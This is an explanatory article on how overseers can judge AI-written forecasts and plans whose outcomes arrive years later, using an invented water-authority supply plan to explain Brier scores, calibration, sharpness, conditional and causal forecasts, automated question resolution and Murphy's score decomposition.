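# Judging AI predictions and plans whose outcomes come years after the decision

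## What has to be judged, and the terms used to judge it

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what later happened. Weather services developed most of its methods, and statisticians and economists later adopted them. Because it depends on outcomes, it is hard to apply to forecasts and plans that reach ten or fifteen years ahead, which somebody has to accept or reject long before events can show whether they were right. AI systems now write such forecasts and plans on request.

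In an invented example, the board of a regional water authority receives a supply plan from an AI system in December 2026. The plan is to cut leakage, build a reservoir and charge more for water in dry summers. The system also forecasts a 60% chance that supply will meet demand in every year through 2040 if the board adopts the plan. The board votes that month, but it may have to wait fourteen years for the outcome.

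The board is the overseer in this case, meaning the person or body that must approve, limit or reject what an AI system proposes. Real water companies face decisions of this kind. The Environment Agency's *Water resources planning guideline* (2023), which applies to England and Wales, requires companies to forecast supply and demand over at least 25 years, and suggests 50 years or more where the risks justify it. Companies must write a new plan at least every five years and review it annually.

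### Why an ordinary test comes too late

If the authority wanted an AI tool for reading water meters from photographs, it could test the tool on a thousand photographs that its staff had already read, count the errors and then decide whether to buy. The supply plan has only one outcome to check, and that outcome may not be known until the end of 2040. The board has to act at the start, and the authority will have spent the money before it learns the result. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who publish a guide to the subject, compares a forecast to an experiment, which should not be called complete until its result is known.

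The AI model will also be gone. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1, dated August 2025, in August 2026 and of Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 2025, on 30 November 2026. The company says it will retire its newest models no earlier than 9 November 2027. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5, dated August 2025, for shutdown on 11 December 2026. At that pace the authority's supplier would go through about ten models before 2040.

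Anthropic concedes that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies, and it has committed to preserving the weights of old models (the numbers that make up a trained model). So somebody may be able to run the 2026 model again in 2040. But the 60% came from a forecasting system, which combines an AI model with search tools, prompts and averaging, and running the model again would restore only part of that system. A good result in 2040 would be evidence in favour of a product that the authority can no longer buy, and would be evidence about the product then on sale only as far as the two are similar.

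### The terms

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. It is one day for tomorrow's rain and up to fourteen years for the supply plan. A question settles when its outcome becomes known. A shortage in 2031 would settle the board's question immediately as a failure, but it cannot settle as a success before the end of 2040. So in a batch of such forecasts, all running to 2040, every one that had settled by 2033 would have failed.

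The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed the original version in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). That version adds the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and its values are twice those of the version commonly used today. On today's scale, single forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 score as follows.

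| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it does not, so the change improves the expected score only if the event is more than 75% likely. The table also shows that one outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. If the supply plan succeeds, a rival system that predicted 90% will look far better than the one that predicted 60%, even if 60% was the right probability in 2026.

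*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating her true belief. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If she believes an event has probability p but states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can change only the second term, which is zero when q equals p and grows with the square of any exaggeration or hedge.

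With a belief of 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives a worse one of 0.33. Many scoring rules that look reasonable don't favor stating the true belief. If the authority only counted how often a system was on the right side of 50%, the supplier could report every 60% as 100% without hurting the system's score.

A forecaster is calibrated if about 20% of the events she rates at 20% happen, and likewise at every other level. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier describes, it rained after only about half of those that gave rain a probability of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they were poorly calibrated. Their probabilities were too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. Statisticians can split the Brier score into parts that separately measure calibration and the ability to tell such occasions apart.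 Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one.

The base rate is how often a kind of event happens. If 11 of 20 comparable past plans met demand for their whole period, the base rate is 55%. Sharpness is how far forecasts are from the base rate or, for a predicted range, how narrow the range is. Against a base rate of 55%, forecasts of 95% or 10% are sharp. The board's forecast of 60% is diffuse because it is close to the 55% that anyone could have given after looking up the 20 plans.

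Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness is a property of the forecasts alone, while calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. The board can therefore see in 2026 how sharp the forecast is, but it can't directly see how well calibrated it is. The paper also argues that forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

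The order matters because calibration alone is easy to achieve. Gneiting and Raftery note that a forecast of the base rate is the same at any time horizon. It is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness. A system that answered "55%" to every question about supply plans could be calibrated at fourteen years as well as at fourteen days, provided the base rate held, but it would not help the board choose between two plans. A diffuse forecast is not necessarily bad, though, because for some distant events nobody has the information to justify a sharper one.

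Skill is the improvement in score over a stated baseline, as a fraction of the baseline's score. The simplest baseline is to forecast the base rate every time:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Brier worked through ten rain forecasts. It rained three times out of ten, so a person with no insight who said 30% each time would have scored 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095, which makes their skill about 55%. Nobody could have known the 30% rate in advance, but forecasting 20% each time, a baseline taken from older records, would have scored 0.22.

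Raw scores are misleading when some questions are easier than others. In a place where rain falls on 1% of days, forecasting a 1% chance every day gives a Brier score of about 0.01 but a skill of zero. A board therefore learns very little from a supplier's claim that its AI system has a low Brier score unless the supplier also names the questions and the baseline.

### A probability, a range and a plan

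The board may receive three kinds of thing from an AI system, and they need different treatment.

A probability such as the 60% is for an event that either happens or doesn't, so the Brier score applies to it directly once someone has defined exactly what counts as meeting demand.

A predicted range gives the probability that a quantity will fall between two values, such as an 80% chance that demand in 2040 will lie between 400 and 460 million litres a day. Checking only whether such ranges contain the outcome is a poor test, because a system can pass it by making them very wide. Gneiting and Raftery propose an interval score that also penalises width. In the version where lower is better, the score is the width of the range plus, if the outcome falls outside, a multiple of its distance from the nearer end. For an 80% range, the multiple is ten.

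A cautious range of 350 to 520 scores 170 whether demand turns out to be 450 or 480. The narrower range of 400 to 460 scores 60 if demand is 450, but 60 + 10 × 20 = 260 if demand is 480.

A plan is harder to judge than either, because it combines many forecasts with claims about what its actions will cause. For example, under the Environment Agency's planning guideline, a water company forecasts its supply and demand. If it finds a deficit, it considers ways to add water and reduce use, then justifies its preferred programme.

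Every item in that programme comes with a claim of the form "if we do this, demand will be lower than if we do not". Such a claim compares two futures, only one of which will happen. If the board rejects the plan, the 60% forecast can never be checked, because it was a forecast of what would follow from adoption. If the board adopts the plan and the water lasts until 2040, the reservoir may be the reason, or demand may have fallen because a large factory closed in 2030.

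The plan will also change over time. Under the English and Welsh rules, a company that adopted a plan in December 2026 would have to publish at least two more before the end of 2040. The agency also recommends adaptive planning, in which a company sets out its most likely route along with alternatives. Such revision is sensible, but it means the programme in force in 2040 will probably differ from the one the AI system forecast. An overseer therefore cannot grade the plan with a single score, but can grade the separate forecasts in it and must assess its causal claims using other evidence.

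### What weather forecasters have and the board lacks

By 1950 meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to score forecasts. Brier worried that forecasters were tempted to work out which forecast would score well, because they found this easier than analysing the weather. His new score was meant to remove that temptation. Some of its first users, who forecast rain over six-hour periods, complained about it, in some cases because they were disappointed at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

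The method succeeded because it had many outcomes to work with. In *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked about 7.1 million rain-probability forecasts that three American providers issued for 753 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2009. They had roughly 250,000 forecasts for each provider at each lead time.

Their test of calibration can detect smaller biases when there are more forecasts. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and makes N forecasts of 60%, the share of those events that happen should, 99 times in 100, fall within 2.58 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ N) of 60%. With 25,000 forecasts, that range is 59.2% to 60.8%. With 40 forecasts, the smallest group that Bickel and colleagues would use, the range is 40% to 80%.

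The water authority has one forecast. Pooling it with forecasts for 39 other authorities would give 40, but one long national drought could cause most of the plans to fail, so the pool would provide much less information than 40 independent trials. Having few independent forecasts also makes skill scores easier to game. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on the Brier score, which is proper. The gain from hedging a Brier skill score becomes negligible only as independent forecasts accumulate.

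Base rates are also less reliable for water plans than for rain forecasts. The frequency of rain at a given station changes slowly, and Gneiting and colleagues link one of their definitions of calibration to the existence of a stable climate. The success rate of water plans is less stable because it depends on population, law and building costs, and the 20 old plans come from decades that may not resemble the 2030s. The board's plan is also meant to change the outcome, while a rain forecast has no effect on the rain.

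The board therefore faces two questions before it votes. The first is how much anybody can know in December 2026 about the accuracy of a forecast for 2040, when only indirect evidence is available. The second is how much money and freedom to act the board should commit on the strength of a forecast that is calibrated but diffuse. This question remains even if the indirect evidence is reassuring, because a calibrated 60% still leaves a 40% chance of running short and hardly improves on the base rate.

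## Stating forecasts and plans so that they can be scored

Neither question has a useful answer while the forecast is vague. "A 60% chance that supply will meet demand" gives a probability but doesn't define "meet demand", so two engineers looking back in 2041 on a period with three hosepipe bans could disagree about whether the plan had succeeded. The board needs to define the term before it votes, because by 2041 the people involved will have reasons to prefer one reading.

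### Why old forecasts were hard to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He could learn very little, and his report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, mostly lists the reasons why.

Some forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no accuracy threshold for "reliable". The threshold could have been a maximum Brier score, since Brier had published his measure in 1950.

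Other forecasts were precise, but the data to check them were missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources, but both gave figures only for other years, so the researchers had to guess. Few of these old forecasts included probabilities. Some forecasters wrote "likely", which different people use for very different odds.

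### A claim that a stranger could mark

A stranger who opens the file in 2041 needs an event, a threshold, a date, a data source and a rule for what to do if the source has disappeared. For the water plan, the question might read:

> If the board adopts the plan by 31 December 2026, will the authority avoid, from 2027 through 2040, any shortage that leaves 1,000 or more homes without piped water for at least 24 hours?

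The authority's annual returns to its regulator settle the question. If the returns stop, or no longer cover such incidents, the regulator's own records replace them. If those are missing too, three engineers appointed by the regulator decide from whatever evidence remains. If the engineers can't decide, the question is void and goes unscored.

Under this wording, hosepipe bans don't count as failures. If they did, the right probability might be far lower. The AI system therefore has to forecast again once the wording is final, because its original 60% may have been for a different question. The condition covers only the vote, so the forecast has to allow for later revisions of the plan.

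This much precision takes work, and it can leave out what people care about most. Muehlhauser admits that most forecasts by the foundation's own staff were too imprecise to score, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were often impossible to define or took too much effort to define. The board, for example, may care whether the river stays healthy, which no single measurement captures. A panel of judges can make almost any vague forecast scoreable, but is often too expensive.

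### Taking the plan apart

The plan depends on forecasts about its parts. Some of these will be resolved years before the main question and can serve as early indicators. The figures here are invented.

| Part | Claim | Data source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Demand in 2040 averages at most 460 million litres a day | Returns to the regulator | 90% |
| Rainfall | No two-year total through 2040 falls below the 1961–2020 minimum | National weather service | 85% |
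| Completion | The reservoir supplies customers by 31 December 2033 | Regulator's certificate | 80% |
| Cost | Spending to the end of 2035 is at most £900 million in 2026 prices | Audited accounts | 90% |

Suppose the plan succeeds only if all four claims come true. If the claims are independent, the board can multiply their probabilities (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90) to get about 55%, compared with the AI system's forecast of 60%.

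It could still be right, because a reservoir that finishes late is also more likely to go over budget. When failures tend to happen together, the chance that none happens is higher than if they were independent. Say the programme stays within budget 98% of the time when the reservoir is on time, but only 58% of the time when it is late. The overall chance of staying within budget is still 90% (0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.58), but the chance that the reservoir is both on time and within budget rises from 72% to 78.4%, which lifts the joint probability from 55% to 60%.

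Dependence can also work the other way. If demand stays low because the regional economy shrinks, the authority will collect less from bills and may struggle to finish the reservoir. The four probabilities alone are compatible with any joint probability from 45%, if no two failures coincide, to 80%, if the other failures happen only when the reservoir is late. The board should therefore ask for a separate forecast of the joint probability, along with the dependence the system assumed.

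This arithmetic also oversimplifies the real plan. A late reservoir would be harmless in a wet decade, and pollution in the river could cause a shortage even if all four claims came true. So the file still includes the direct question about shortages alongside the four claims.

Splitting a question into smaller ones may also improve the forecast. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent break each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones and forecast those first. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the split version did better in 94% of random resamplings of the questions. Some of the gain may have come from fresher news, since the research on the smaller questions took place two days after the research on the originals. All the questions had lead times of about three months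 or less, so the result is weak evidence that splitting would improve forecasts about 2040.

The same researchers noticed that large institutions almost never did something within three months of announcing that they intended to do it. The board might take this into account when it reads the completion date.

### What happens after adoption and what the plan causes

The 60% is a forecast of what will happen if the board adopts the plan. It isn't an estimate of how much the plan helps, and the two can be very different. Suppose the AI system relied on the records of 100 similar authorities:

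| Authorities | Adopted such a plan | Did not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 28 of 40 succeeded (70%) | 7 of 10 succeeded (70%) |
| Poorly funded | 2 of 10 succeeded (20%) | 8 of 40 succeeded (20%) |
| All | 30 of 50 succeeded (60%) | 15 of 50 succeeded (30%) |

A system that forecast a 60% chance of enough water with the plan and 30% without it would be well calibrated on these authorities, even though the plan made no difference to any of them. Well-funded authorities were more likely to adopt the plan, and more likely to have enough water whether or not they adopted it. A board that took the gap between the two forecasts for the plan's effect would pay for a reservoir that did not improve its chance of having enough water.

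Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(success | adopt) and the causal one as P(success | do(adopt)). The "do" means somebody imposes the condition, regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to it. If somebody had made all 100 authorities adopt the plan, 45 would have succeeded, the same number as if somebody had forbidden all of them to adopt it.

One remedy is to compare cases that share the same background conditions, as the rows of the table do for funding. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a version for AI systems. Ten yes-or-no background variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to forecast separately, but an AI system can forecast each one. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if it leaves out a variable that matters, and the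 board can't be sure that the system has included them all.

Even in a good pair of conditional forecasts, only one can be checked, because the other's condition never occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) accounts for this by defining a conditional forecast as correct only if it is right both for conditions that can occur and for those that can't be observed.

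The paper also covers forecasts that change their own outcomes. If a confident forecast of success would lead the authority to neglect its leaks and run short, while a pessimistic one would lead it to repair them and succeed, neither forecast can be right. Asking for a separate forecast for each action removes this problem, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the action chosen. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up where Bosse and colleagues work, sells conditional forecasts like these. According to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent.

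### How AI systems handle conditional and causal questions

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who spoke to staff there in November 2026, reports that the systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. The staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at such questions than top superforecasters (people with the best records in past forecasting tournaments). They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months.

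The institute has also found a way to score causal forecasts, using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give a forecaster a report on a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. For causal questions, they copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and play on. They tell the forecaster what they changed and score the forecast against what happens in the altered game.

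Researchers altered a game in two ways, by switching a civilisation's government to a republic and by adding 500 gold to its treasury. For all nine AI models tested, forecasts that took the change into account were closer on average to what happened in the altered game than the original forecasts were. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

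A control run with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is less encouraging. When the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing, the Brier score barely moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real switch to a republic, it worsened to 0.360. The researchers take this as a sign that the model responded to the content of the change, not just to the word "if", but a model can do that and still get the effects of the change wrong.

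Lee and colleagues call these runs demonstrations. The game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents. The current version scores each forecast against a single continuation, so luck affects the result. As a next step, they propose replaying each branch many times, which would reveal the actual probabilities. Rankings of 30 models on ordinary Freeciv questions correlate moderately (0.43) with rankings on real-world questions. It is unknown whether causal skill carries over in the same way.

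Randomised trials offer a real-world test because they assign a policy at random to measure its effects. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, due to open in December 2026 with $500,000 in prizes for its pilot, will score forecasts of social science trials whose results are not yet out. Entrants must submit by March 2027, and the organisers expect to name winners in January 2028. The water authority could run its own trial by charging randomly chosen districts more in a dry summer, but it can't test a reservoir this way.

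Where a trial is impossible, a statistical model can estimate what would have happened without the policy. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for 40 questions about changes to the fact-checking system of Weibo, a Chinese social network. A model fitted to earlier data projects activity without the change, and a difference of more than 20% from that projection counts as an effect. The researchers chose the 20% threshold after seeing how many questions would fall into each category. A board that wants to use this method to settle causal claims should write down the model and the threshold before it adopts the plan, because changing either one can change the answer.

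### Letting AI write and settle the questions

A plan broken down this way may produce hundreds of questions. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert who needed 13 minutes on average to settle a question, even with AI help. Their system automates both writing and settling questions. AI agents read news articles and company material, search the web and draft questions. Other agents check each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent will be able to settle it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 were kept. Three agents later settled each question, and a fourth, using a different model, decided when they disagreed.

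The expert checked 100 of the settled questions. Three should have been void because the data were unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The system had settled four of the 100 incorrectly. Allowing for the small sample, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and that the system settled about 95% correctly, with an error rate between 1.6% and 9.8%. They estimate that about 8% of questions are void on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

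*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) is much more pessimistic. Adler leads the question-writing team at the forecasting company Good Judgment, so he has a stake in the matter. He and a colleague asked four leading chatbots to write questions about the war in Ukraine. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without defining how to measure them, and Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures existed.

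Both accounts can be true, because Bosse and colleagues discarded nine out of ten draft questions. Even then, outside forecasters rated 12 of 149 questions they kept as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A board that asks a chatbot for a list of questions will get drafts that haven't been filtered this way.

Errors in settling forecasts worsen the scores of sharp forecasters most. If a random share e of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round, the expected Brier score rises by e × (1 − 2g), where g is the average gap between forecast and true outcome. The table shows the effect of a 5% error rate on perfectly calibrated forecasters.

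| Every forecast | True Brier score | Expected score with 5% of outcomes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.088 |

If 5% of answers are reversed, the diffuse forecaster's score barely worsens, while the sharp forecaster's nearly doubles. The sharp forecaster also looks overconfident, because only 90.5% of the events she gave a 95% chance appear to have happened. In the sample of 100, only two of the four errors were reversed answers, and the other two were questions that should have been void, so assuming 5% probably overstates the harm in that set.

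Real errors also follow patterns. The AI agents had trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened, and sometimes took a lack of search results as proof. If the same model writes a forecast and later judges whether it came true, one mistaken belief could make a bad forecast look good.

Longer lead times probably raise the error rate, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Bosse and colleagues settled their questions within about four months of writing them. Over fourteen years, agencies merge, definitions change and web pages vanish. If each data source had a 2% chance of disappearing each year, about a quarter would be gone by 2040. Many outcomes would then depend on the fallback rules, so those rules need as much care as the questions.

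### What to archive

The board should keep the full text of each question, with its settling rules, next to the probability that the system gave. It should also keep the system's reasoning and copies of the documents that the system read, because links break. It should record the exact model version, prompts, search tools and number of runs averaged, so that reviewers can tell which forecasting system the eventual score applies to, even after the supplier has retired the model. Each forecast should be dated so that reviewers can tell what nobody could have known at the time. An outside body, such as the authority's auditor, should hold a copy so that neither the supplier nor the board can quietly improve the forecast later.

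FutureSearch published an archive of this kind for 1,417 questions from late 2025. Each entry has the criteria for settling the question, background, pages of research, a forecast and the outcome. The board can also use saved research right away, by giving the same documents to a rival model in December 2026 and comparing the answers. Forecasts for the plans the board rejects belong in the file too, because choosing among plans affects how the chosen plan's forecast should be interpreted.

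The file also needs to state when each question will be settled and which office is responsible for settling it. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range forecasting studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

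## Scoring settled forecasts: reliability, resolution and sharpness

A supplier that has kept such an archive can show the board how its system did on questions that have already settled. The usual summary is an average Brier score, which depends on both the quality of the forecasts and the difficulty of the questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two.

### Murphy's split

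To apply it, someone sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, with all the 10% forecasts in one group, all the 20% forecasts in the next, and so on. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − rₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (rₖ − b)²

Uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

N is the number of forecasts, and nₖ is the number in group k. The forecasters gave every event in that group the probability fₖ, and a share rₖ of those events happened. The base rate b is the share of all events that happened. Σ means adding up over the groups.

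Reliability is the average squared gap between the probabilities forecasters stated and how often the events happened. The name is confusing, because a high value is bad and a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is high when events in some groups happen much more often than in others, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the events happen.

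Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a probability of 0.3. Forecaster B gives 0.1 to 50 of them, of which 5 happen, and 0.5 to the other 50, of which 25 happen. Forecaster C divides the events into the same two groups but gives 0 to the first and 0.6 to the second.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
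|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 0 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A and B are both calibrated, but only B distinguishes more likely events from less likely ones. Events in B's two groups happened 10% and 50% of the time, each 0.2 away from the base rate, so B's resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. C has the same resolution, but its forecasts differ from the true frequency by 0.1 in both groups, which adds a reliability penalty of 0.1², or 0.01. C therefore scores worse than B, even though its forecasts are sharper.

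Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* explains the split through recalibration, which replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. For C, 0 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.5, which are B's forecasts. Reliability is how much recalibration lowers C's Brier score (0.18 − 0.17), and resolution is how far the recalibrated score is below the score for always forecasting the base rate (0.21 − 0.17).

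Overconfidence can worsen a forecaster's Brier score more than their insight improves it. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), Siegert constructs a forecaster who uses six probabilities equally often. Five are exactly right, but the sixth is 100% for events that happen 55% of the time. The reliability penalty of 0.034 exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so this forecaster scores worse than someone who always states the base rate.

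*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) reports a similar result for real rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using a refined version of the split. A leading European weather model told wet days from dry ones better than a simple forecast based on past records, with a resolution of 0.044 against 0.032. It still scored worse, 0.266 against 0.234, because its reliability term was 0.066. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.244.

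The split also shows where an AI model falls short. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, a betting site, without letting them search for information. Claude Opus had a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215 on questions that settled after mid-2025, nearly all of them after its training data ended. Its score was therefore 0.193, which is a skill of about 10%. Perfect recalibration would have raised its skill only to 16%, so its main weakness was resolution.

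On questions that had settled by the end of 2024, the same model had a worse Brier score (0.207), even though its resolution was higher (0.048) and it could have learned some of the answers in training. It was less well calibrated on those questions, and their uncertainty was higher (0.233). The model was worse at telling events apart on the newer questions, but anyone comparing only the two Brier scores would conclude the opposite.

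Averaging scores over easy and hard questions can also hide how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) has an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. Always stating the base rate gives an average Brier score of 0.149. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses improves this to 0.125. Another forecaster could get the same score with no insight into the rare events and a Brier score on the coin tosses only 19% lower than the base rate gives. A board that cares about rare failures should therefore ask for a separate score on them.

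### What sharpness reveals before the outcome

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Then rₖ equals fₖ in every group and reliability is zero. The average forecast equals the base rate, so resolution becomes the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. That is their variance, which is a measure of sharpness. Murphy's formula shrinks to:

Brier score = b(1 − b) − variance of the forecasts

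The variance is the mean of f² minus b², where f stands for a single forecast. Substituting this leaves b minus the mean of f². Since b is also the mean of f:

Expected Brier score = mean of f(1 − f)

For a single forecast, this is the p(1 − p) that remained earlier when a forecaster stated her true belief.

For B, the two values of f(1 − f) are 0.09 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.17, the score in the table. The variance of B's forecasts is 0.04, and 0.21 − 0.04 is also 0.17.

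f(1 − f) depends only on the forecast, so anyone can calculate it on the day the forecast is made. For C it is 0 on half the questions and 0.24 on the rest, an average of 0.12. A board that assumed all three forecasters were calibrated would have expected C to win easily with a score of 0.12, but C scored 0.18. The board can't observe calibration when it makes its decision, so it can rely on the expected score only as far as it trusts that the forecaster is calibrated.

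How much this assumption matters depends on the forecast. If events given probability f really happen at rate r, the expected score is worse than f(1 − f) by (r − f)(1 − 2f). Suppose the true rate is 20 percentage points below the stated probability:

| Forecast | True rate | Expected score if calibrated | Actual expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.280 |
| 95% | 75% | 0.048 | 0.228 |

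The penalty for the same error is more than four times as large at 95% as at 60%. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so forecasts close to 50% can be expected to have fairly predictable but fairly poor scores.

For the water plan, the board can calculate in 2026 how much the AI system's forecast improves on the base rate, assuming the forecast is calibrated. If the probability is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating the 55% base rate gives 0.2425. The forecast therefore improves the expected score by about 1%. Whether that should affect the vote depends on what a shortage and a reservoir would cost.

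### The sharpness principle

The formula implies that, among calibrated forecasters who answer the same questions, the one whose forecasts vary most has the best expected Brier score. This explains why Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. They conjectured more generally that a forecaster who follows this rule ends up with the ideal forecast, which uses the true probabilities. They also found that a forecaster can meet some weaker definitions of calibration while being sharper than the ideal forecaster.

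Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, reports that Tsyplakov proved the principle in 2011 for the strict kind of calibration used in Murphy's split. Tsyplakov doubted its practical value because it applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts. A board that used calibration as an entry test would reject C and keep A, although C has the better score. Pohle's more general version is to seek high resolution and low miscalibration together, since improving one may require giving up some of the other. For the Brier score, this means maximizing resolution minus reliability.

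The principle is still useful as a warning about incentives. A supplier can immediately make a system's forecasts sharper by pushing every probability towards 0 or 100%. Resolution would stay the same as long as the forecasts still sorted the events into the same groups, and the damage to reliability would show only once the outcomes were settled.

### Predicted ranges

The simplest check of whether ranges are calibrated is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 AI models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions with numerical answers and let them search an archive of news articles. The best model's ranges covered 79.1% of the answers and the worst model's covered 61.5%, so all the models were overconfident.

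Forecast ranges can have good coverage and still be biased. If a system's 80% ranges for water demand are too low, outcomes might fall above the range 18% of the time and below it 2% of the time. Coverage would still be 80%, but an authority that planned for the top of the range would run short almost twice as often as it expected. For this reason, *t₀* (2026), which introduces an AI model for forecasting series of measurements, reports how often outcomes fall below each end of a range as well as how often they fall inside it.

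Forecast ranges can also have nearly the right coverage while being much wider than necessary. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts by an ideal forecaster and by one who always gave the long-run distribution. The two forecasters' 90% ranges covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes respectively, but the second forecaster's ranges were 41% wider.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures calibration and sharpness together. For any threshold, such as 420 million litres a day, a predicted distribution implies a probability that demand will be at or below it. The squared gap between this probability and the outcome is a Brier score. The CRPS adds up these squared gaps over all possible thresholds. It has the same units as the predicted quantity, and lower scores are better.

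Suppose a system gives equal weight to demand of 410, 430 and 450, and the outcome is 440. For any threshold between 410 and 430, the system gives a one-third probability that demand is at or below it, but demand turned out to be above it. This range contributes 20 × (1/3)², or 2.2, to the CRPS. Adding the other ranges gives a total of 7.8. A single prediction of 430 would have scored 10, its absolute error, and a wider spread of 380, 430 and 480 would have scored 14.4.

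Siegert's method of comparing original, recalibrated and baseline forecasts also works for the CRPS. He applied it to 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperature and found a resolution of 0.079°C against the long-run distribution, but only 0.043°C against a rule based on the previous summer's temperature. Temperatures had been rising, so the long-run distribution was too easy to beat. A system that forecasts water demand could likewise earn credit just for continuing a trend.

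When outcomes arrive quickly, forecasters can use them to correct poor coverage. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) adjusts the ranges from AI weather models using their past errors. Most of the original ranges covered too few outcomes. The correction brought coverage very close to the target at lead times from 1 to 15 days and left the CRPS almost unchanged, so it made the ranges more reliable without adding much information about the weather. Forecasts of 2040 can't be corrected this way because there are no past errors from the same system to use.

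### How grouping changes the result

Murphy's formula is exact when forecasters use only a few distinct probabilities. An AI system may give forecasts such as 31%, 32% and 34.7%, with hardly any two the same. Analysts then usually sort the forecasts into bins, such as 30% to 40%, and their choice of bins affects the reliability and resolution scores.

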